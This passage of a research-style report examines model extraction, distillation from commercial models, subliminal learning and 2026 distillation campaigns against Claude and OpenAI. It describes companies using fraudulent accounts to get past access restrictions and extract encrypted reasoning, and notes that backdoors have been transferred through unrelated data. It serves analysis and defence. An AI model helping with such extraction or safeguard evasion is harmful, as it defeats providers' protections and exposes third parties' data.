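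An earlier version of the study put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two online critics, Sturb and LawrenceC, showed in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that its scoring inflated the results of small models. This made the trend line too flat, so a high score implied too large a model. They also found that around 10% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li corrected the scoring and removed many of the faulty questions, which roughly halved the estimate. The critics considered the basic idea sound, and the method seems to work for estimating orders of magnitude, but with errors this large it can't settle whether one closed model is larger than another of similar ability.

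*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates only a model's minimum size. It measures how well the model continues widely copied works, such as religious texts and classic literature, that appear in nearly every developer's training data. A model that has memorized more of them must have more capacity. On open models, the method gave reliable lower bounds.

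### How much of a frontier model anyone has recovered

Researchers have recovered the widths of a handful of commercial language models and the projection matrices of two small ones, both now retired. If gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of 4,096 and 7 billion parameters, its vocabulary of 100,000 would give it a projection matrix of about 410 million parameters, or 6% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past that layer, because the layers before it are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the matrix itself. Nobody has published an attack that recovers all the weights of a frontier model from its answers.

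The attack on the last layer is even less of a risk to the accounting firm, which built its assistant from a public model whose original projection matrix anyone can download. If the firm trained a LoRA adapter on the inner layers, the projection matrix hasn't changed, and the attack would reveal nothing about the tickets. The attack could reveal which public model the firm started from, because Finlayson and colleagues found that the set of logits a model can produce identifies that model. The public model's developer could use this to check whether the firm was complying with its licence.

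## Distillation experiments: how much of a model its answers carry over

A competitor can acquire a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training its own model, the student, on the answers of the original, the teacher. How much the student learns depends partly on what it could already do.

### Learning from probabilities and from text

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) set out the standard distillation method as a way for developers to make their own large models cheaper to run. The method relies on the probabilities that a classifier gives to wrong answers. In the paper's example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A student model trained only on the label "BMW" doesn't see these relative probabilities.

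Small probabilities barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues first divide the logits by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the accounting firm's fault classifier gives three possible faults logits of 6, 3 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, which gives the student a much stronger signal about the less likely faults. The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher and returns to a temperature of 1 afterwards. If the correct labels are available too, the loss is

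$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,H\bigl(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\bigr) + \lambda\,H\bigl(y, q^{(1)}\bigr), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$$

where $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct label. A small $\lambda$ usually works best. The factor $T^2$ is there because a higher temperature shrinks the gradients from the teacher's probabilities by about that much.

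On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they adjusted one constant, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits, which indicated which of those images looked a little like a 3.

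For a language model, the same loss applies to every token of an answer. But many services return only text, so the student trains on the teacher's answers with the ordinary pretraining loss. Each position supplies one token instead of a probability for every token, so the student may need more answers to learn as much.

### Right answers and the same answers

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two measures of a copy. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. If the firm's fault classifier sorts 90 of 100 tickets correctly, a copy could sort 92 correctly and still agree with the original on only 85. A competitor with a product to sell wants accuracy, while an attacker who plans to use the copy to prepare another attack,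 such as membership inference, needs fidelity.

On a set of small colour photographs, a student model came within 2.5 percentage points of its teacher's 95.75% accuracy with only 4,000 queries, because it also trained on other images without querying the teacher for their labels.

Fidelity is harder to achieve by distillation. Jagielski and colleagues trained students on a teacher's labels for pictures of clothing. Even when a student had the same random starting weights as the teacher and saw the data in the same order, the two agreed on only 93.7% of test images. With a different start and order, they agreed on 93.4%. On random noise, agreement was about 60% to 66%. Tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic are enough to make two training runs diverge, so distillation is a poor way to get the exact copy that parameter recovery aims at.

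### Copying classifiers with meaningless queries

An attacker can train a student without the teacher's training data or queries related to its task. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, queried image classifiers with random pictures unrelated to their tasks and trained students on the answers. This worked even when the student had a different architecture, and the researchers made a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service for as little as $30. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-tested the attack, notes that it assumes the service returns a complete set of probabilities and the attacker starts from a public pretrained model.

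*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) did the same with text. The teachers were versions of Google's pretrained language model BERT, fine-tuned for particular tasks, and the students started from the public BERT. Some queries were random strings of words, and others came from Wikipedia.

| Task | Teacher | Student, random words | Student, Wikipedia text | Estimated cost |
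|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | $62 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | $388 |
| Find the answer in a passage (word-overlap score) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | $115 |

Hiding the teacher's probabilities made little difference. Students trained on Wikipedia text with only the teacher's top label scored 91.3% on film reviews and 77.1% on sentence pairs.

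The student's own pretraining mattered much more. Krishna and colleagues trained a small network on the passage task without BERT's pretraining. It scored 79.5 when trained on the teacher's answers to real questions, but 58.9 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random words. The meaningless queries probably taught the pretrained students what the task was, while their knowledge of language came from BERT's pretraining. A student that started from the larger version of BERT also beat one that started from the smaller version, even when the teacher was the smaller version.

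### Imitating a chat assistant

After ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style, although at first they seemed to have caught up with it. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Before training on ChatGPT's answers, Meta's LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Afterwards it did so in 81%, about as often as a second ChatGPT answer to the same question. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, whether or not the content was right.

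Tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving showed little or no improvement. On factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the 13-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the student on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers resembling the test, its score rose to 27, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

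Their explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. The imitation data was about a thousandth the size of the pretraining data, which was too little to teach a student model everything ChatGPT knew but enough to cover one narrow task.

Gudibande and colleagues consider companies that fine-tune an off-the-shelf model on proprietary data to be comparatively vulnerable to imitation. This applies to the accounting firm, because a competitor can download the same public model and then has to copy only the assistant's skill at answering questions about one product.

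### Why worked solutions teach more than answers

Later experiments with reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer, achieved much larger gains on difficult tasks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with smaller models that it had trained on R1's output. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) reports that one of these, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 86.8% of 500 mathematics problems and 14.4% of those in the 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition.

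In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, selected for difficulty, diversity and quality. The fine-tuned model solved 15 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME (50%), and 17 (57%) when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a score of 16.7%, or 5 problems, for the same Qwen model without this training.

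A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics that is new to a model of this size. The traces probably taught the student to work at length and check its steps, using knowledge it already had, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' account of fine-tuning.

A school problem shows what a trace adds. An aeroplane has 12 rows of eight seats, and passengers may use only three quarters of the seats. How many stay empty? Training on the answer alone makes "24" more likely after this question, which helps little with similar problems. A trace that works out 12 × 8 = 96 and then takes a quarter of 96 gives the student small steps that it can reuse. The student also learns to write such steps itself, so it no longer has to get from the question to the answer in a single step.

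Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, compared the two kinds of training, using recent commercial models as teachers and the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the student:

| Training data | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
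| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The untrained student's scores in the first row are so low that it may often have failed to give its answer in the expected form, so the table probably overstates how much mathematics the traces taught. The comparison with final answers is more informative, and there the traces added about 50 points on the school problems but only one to five on the harder ones, perhaps because a student this small can't follow the steps.

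Reasoning traces also matter less when the rest of the answer already shows the steps. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes student models that learned to operate websites from a teacher's recorded actions and reasoning. Without the reasoning, their success rate fell from 41.5% to 33.6%. With a teacher that had a larger thinking budget, it fell to 24.4%, possibly because that teacher put less of its reasoning into the visible text. Many providers now show users only a summary of the reasoning, or none.

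A trace can be useful even if it ends in a wrong answer. In *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), students trained on all of a teacher's traces did better than students trained only on traces with correct answers. Some of that advantage may come from having more data.

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. R1's traces often failed to help a student with three billion parameters, and students learned less from teachers in distant model families.

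### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a trait from a teacher's answers even when no reader would see it in them. They called this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, a researcher instructs the teacher to love cats and has it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards answers that contain anything but numbers. The student trains on the remaining answers, without the instruction, and then names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

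The usual explanation depends on the two models having the same starting weights $\theta_0$. Suppose that the teacher's weights have since moved by a small amount $d$, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs for some prompt change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J d$, and

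$$d \cdot \eta J^\top J d = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt. If $d$ includes a fondness for cats, learning to produce the teacher's numbers can also give the student some of that fondness. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared start matters. They used 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia and counted a run as a success if the student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student.

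| Student compared with teacher | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can occur without shared starting weights, but it is then usually tiny. Some of it may come simply from how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while OLMo models acquired only 5% to 36%. Earlier experiments on chat models had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

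The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used a rank-32 adapter to raise the rate at which a Qwen model named the wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%. The rate was 12.9% when they left out the system prompt from the student's training. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model, so Nief and colleagues' title is probably too sweeping.

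A teacher's outputs can thus carry information about its weights that a filter based on meaning won't catch. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, in the same way. The effect is more likely with the accounting firm's assistant because a competitor can start from the same public model.

But these experiments transferred little information. Raising the probability of "wolf" from 8.9% to 50.4% shortens its codelength by about 2.5 bits, while one of the firm's tickets contains about 600 bits. None of the experiments transferred a document or a customer's details through unrelated text. A competitor's student model is much more likely to learn such details from assistant answers that state them.

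### The gain over training without a teacher

Most experiments on reasoning traces compare a student with its untrained self or with a student that saw only final answers. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) defines the value of traces by training the same student twice on the same questions, once with the traces and once without them:

$$\text{value of traces} = M(\text{trained with traces}) - M(\text{trained on answers only})$$

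where $M$ is the score on some test. A frontier developer has better alternatives than answers alone. It can have its own model attempt problems and reward the correct solutions, as in GRPO, or pay experts to write solutions. What it gains from a rival's answers is therefore

$$\text{gain} = M(\text{budget spent on the rival's answers}) - M(\text{same budget spent on its own methods})$$

None of the experiments above measured this, and their students were far smaller than frontier models.

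Two results suggest that the gain can be modest when the alternative is good. In *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling*, a Qwen2.5-32B model trained on solutions from a fine-tuned version of itself solved 43.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, two problems fewer than the student in *s1*. The comparison is only suggestive, because earlier training had already taught the fine-tuned version to reason at different lengths.

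In the other experiment, Jagielski and colleagues used a teacher trained on a billion private Instagram images. They trained students on a public collection of 1.3 million images, with either the teacher's labels or the existing human ones. The best student's top five guesses included the right label 94.3% of the time with the teacher's labels and 93.7% with the human ones. With a tenth of the images, the figures were 84.8% and 83.5%. The teacher would have been much more useful to someone without human labels.

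A developer close to the frontier may gain mostly time from training on a rival's answers. Gudibande and colleagues argue that imitation can't take a student much beyond its teacher, but it could still save the developer months of work on its own training methods. Measuring that saving would require training two near-frontier models on the same budget, one with a rival's answers and one without.

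## Case reports: distillation campaigns and stolen weights

Laboratory experiments show that a student model can learn from a teacher's answers, but the evidence that companies are copying commercial models this way without permission comes mostly from the providers, who can see the queries, and from the US government. Fewer cases of leaked or stolen weights are known, but outsiders can check more of the facts in those cases.

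### Accusations from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI has complained about unauthorized distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) adds that OpenAI traced most such activity to China and some to Russia. Also in February, Google's threat-intelligence group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Google did not name the culprit, and wrote that private companies and researchers worldwide were trying to copy its models.

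Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that month, gave much more detailed figures. Anthropic says three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers that ran large networks of such accounts.

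Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other providers. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details would be strong evidence if outsiders could check them against the logs, which Anthropic has kept private.

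The White House took up the accusations in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable then named the same three companies, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026).

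In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven laboratories and gave a much higher figure for Alibaba. The new figure covers May to July, so it partly overlaps with the one in the June letter and can't be added to it. All the counts are minimums:

| Laboratory | Exchanges in February report | Exchanges in September report | Period of September count |
|---|---|---|---|
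| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | – |

On 30 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning (*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, and told Johnson it was withholding further information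 for security reasons.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts partly support each other. Both describe the same general trick, getting a model to write out reasoning that the service had encrypted, and both name Moonshot. But they are not fully independent, because American providers share information about these campaigns and OpenAI published three weeks after Anthropic. News coverage adds little confirmation. For example, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, attributes the figures to Anthropic.

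### Other people's data in the campaigns

Some of the exchanges contained confidential data from people uninvolved in the dispute. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude. These conversations included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people.

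According to the same report, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries such as third-party applications. If an engineer at the accounting firm pasted a support ticket into a chatbot that ran through such an intermediary, the ticket could end up in another developer's training data without the firm or its customer knowing. Disputes over distillation are usually between model developers, but in this case the customer would also be at risk, because a model trained on the ticket could memorize its text.

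### What the number of exchanges measures

The exchange counts do not measure the number of training examples. Moonshot used some of its 23 million exchanges to answer customers' questions, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of what it forwarded. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research infrastructure. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

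Changes in the counts over time are also hard to interpret. The figure for DeepSeek rose about 80-fold between the two reports, from 150,000 to 12.1 million. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its campaign, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it, or may have counted forwarded customer requests that it had missed before.

The true total could also be much higher than reported. Transcripts that SenseTime bought from a vendor would appear in Anthropic's logs as somebody else's ordinary use. A competitor in a country where Anthropic does sell access could open a normal paid account and ask varied questions at a moderate rate, and its traffic might look like any other customer's. The published cases are only the ones providers detected, attributed and chose to disclose, so they can't show how common distillation is or which countries' companies do most of it.

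Even an exact count of training examples wouldn't show how much a model gained from them. In the *s1* experiment, a model trained on only 1,000 well-chosen reasoning traces solved half the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, far more than it had solved before that training. So OpenAI's 16,000 prompts could add much more than millions of routine customer questions if they yielded good traces.

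Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in areas such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. However, its report doesn't give the size of the gains, the student model or the alternative that distillation was compared with, so it doesn't establish how much better the Chinese models became than if their developers had spent the same amount on their own methods.

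### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation went further than the providers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

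The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Their evidence is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support for that claim. Ten billion tokens would be less than a tenth of one percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to pretrain its V3 model. A small amount of text could still be central to the later training that teaches a model to reason, but showing that would require evidence of how the companies used the text.

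They recommend that American providers:

1. detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for example by looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage;
2. subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers so that they are less useful for training;
3. share information with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over many services may look harmless on each one.

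The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At most three of the listed models were available by then: GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, all after the stated period.

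Later versions of the DeepSeek models explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 several times in 2025, so GPT-5 could have contributed to one of the last updates, but not to the original R1 or its May 2025 update. MiniMax's M2 presents a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among its sources, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

The agencies most likely combined lists from different periods. That wouldn't make the general accusation false, but it means the list can't be used as evidence of which model was trained on which other model's answers. The list for Moonshot also includes OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, and training on that model's answers requires no fraudulent account.

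The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had already stated that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was never an estimate of the full cost of developing the model.

### Replies from China and from American companies

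The Chinese government rejected the advisory the day after its release. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to its own technology (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). In a statement reported by the state newspaper *Global Times*, the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

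Distillation is a common technique, and Anthropic and the three agencies accept that it is legitimate in itself. But the fact that it is common doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts and hidden reasoning.

The accused companies have said less. Alibaba had not answered the *Global Times* when the newspaper reported on Anthropic's June letter (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The expert who rebutted the letter in that article was Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

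DeepSeek responded more specifically to earlier suspicions when *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025. The company denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's answers, but acknowledged that web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which its base model might have learned indirectly. This is plausible, since people often post chatbot answers online. It also weakens one popular kind of evidence of distillation, because a model that calls itself ChatGPT or copies ChatGPT's style may have picked this up from the web.

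Some American companies also objected to the government's approach. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. According to Caixin Global, the signatories described distillation as essential to evaluating and improving models, and asked policymakers to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping restrictions.

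Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and Meta used distillation to train a model it released in August. Anthropic argued in its February report that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Its June letter asked the government to penalize companies that distil without permission and to clarify antitrust rules, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026). These interests are a reason for someone else to check the evidence, though they don't make the accusations false.

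A lawsuit could force the parties to disclose their records. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines when distillation is unlawful. As a result, no court has yet examined the logs behind these accusations.

### How much distillation explains

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to connect a distillation campaign to a particular model. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. The September advisory repeats that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3.

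Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and K3 was public by 23 July. That left Moonshot about six weeks to collect Fable 5's answers, train on them and release K3. This could be enough time for some fine-tuning, but not for Fable 5 to have shaped most of K3's pretraining.

Anthropic's own September report gives this accusation little support. It says Moonshot sent most of its requests to Opus, a less powerful family of Claude models. It also says that only one distillation case involved Fable or a model of its class, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up and switched to other models. Moonshot may have obtained Fable's answers indirectly, or the agencies may have information that Anthropic left out.

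OpenAI's evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). The campaign that OpenAI later attributed partly to Moonshot peaked after K3 was public, so most of that data could only have helped a later model. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some noted K3's own technical innovations.

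Longer-term trends are another reason for doubt. SCSP, an American think tank worried about distillation, compares the best American and Chinese models in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Later scores on the index were 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for K3.

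Most of the narrowing therefore happened before or around the time the US agencies say the campaigns began. The gap grew during most of 2025, when the agencies say several companies were distilling heavily. Earlier, undetected distillation may have contributed to the narrowing, and the gap might have grown more in 2025 without the campaigns. SCSP concludes that convergence doesn't establish causation and recognizes real Chinese engineering gains. It also describes the providers' counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

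There is enough evidence to believe that large-scale unauthorized collection took place. Two providers reported similar methods, and Anthropic's accounts contain many specific details that the accused companies could try to disprove. There is much less evidence for the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of how these companies build their models.

### Leaked and stolen weights

Anyone who obtains a leaked weights file can verify the leak by running the model and comparing it with the original. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta sent copyright notices to have some copies and download tools removed, but it could not get the leaked copies back. Its copyright in the weights is also doubtful if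 Henderson and Lemley are right.

The leak also distributed other people's text. Cooper and colleagues later found that about a quarter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* could be extracted from the largest of these models. Everyone who downloaded that model received that text, regardless of the terms in Meta's application form.

In a case of insider theft, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with uploading more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, from May 2022, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

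A conviction is much stronger evidence than a company's own report, because the defence could challenge the records and the jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. The case shows that an insider could take valuable AI secrets from a leading company. But the files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, and contained no model weights, so the case does not show that anyone has taken a frontier model this way.

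Theft can also go unnoticed for a long time, since copying a file leaves the original in place. Google discovered most of Ding's uploads months after he made them. A short list of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that theft is rare, particularly when the most capable attackers are also the best at avoiding detection.

Because past cases are such a poor guide, the research organization RAND approached the problem from the attacker's side. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the supply chain, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop:

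| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organizations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

These levels come from expert judgement and known attacks on other systems, not from measured thefts of weights. Nevo and colleagues concluded that no company could reach SL5 at the time and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

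The accounting firm is unlikely to be a priority for a foreign intelligence service, but an employee or contractor could steal its fine-tuned weights. If the firm fine-tuned its assistant with an adapter of 10 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, the file would be about 20 megabytes. That is small enough to email, and the recipient could download the rest of the model for free.

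## Tests of defences that protect training data

A thief who copies the accounting firm's adapter gets whatever it has stored from the tickets. Developers can reduce how much the adapter stores by removing duplicates from the data before training, or by using differential privacy or a changed loss during training. After training, they can filter the model's answers or try to remove particular texts from the weights.

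### Removing duplicates

Web text contains many repeated passages. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Models trained on such collections copied more than 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Models trained after the researchers removed repeated passages produced memorized text a tenth as often, with no loss of accuracy.

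Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that language models generate a passage that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. They drew a million samples from each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on C4 and the other on C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. The model trained without the repeats reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text.

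Deduplication worked less well on the most repeated text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports that deduplication cut the share of passages that models memorized from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. Deduplication made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the deduplication program had missed some of the copies.

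A program that looks for identical runs of 50 tokens can miss near-duplicates. If two 100-token passages differ only at the 40th and 80th tokens, their longest shared run is 39 tokens, so the program finds no match.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-copies add to memorization. They planted 100-token canaries and altered copies of them in the training data of four small models, and used membership inference to compare the effect of the altered copies with that of exact ones. A copy with ten tokens replaced had 60% to 65% of the effect of an exact copy, so two altered copies had more effect than one exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, a copy still had 13% to 19% of the effect. Paraphrases had 13% to 34%. This was apparently due to the words they shared with the original, since preserving the meaning made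 little difference.

The researchers then searched SlimPajama, a training collection whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each and estimated that each also had more than 20,000 near-copies within 50 token edits. Removing near-copies that shared a 50-token run with the original would still leave about 2,500 within 20 edits. Many near-copies come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts. Most text has far fewer copies, but SlimPajama contains over 700,000 passages that occur at least 1,000 times.

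Support tickets often follow templates. If an engineer sends 200 customers the same short reply with different names and invoice numbers, exact-match deduplication may keep all 200. Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of each ticket, and the model usually trains on that copy several times during fine-tuning, which can be enough to make it extractable.

### How differential privacy limits an attacker

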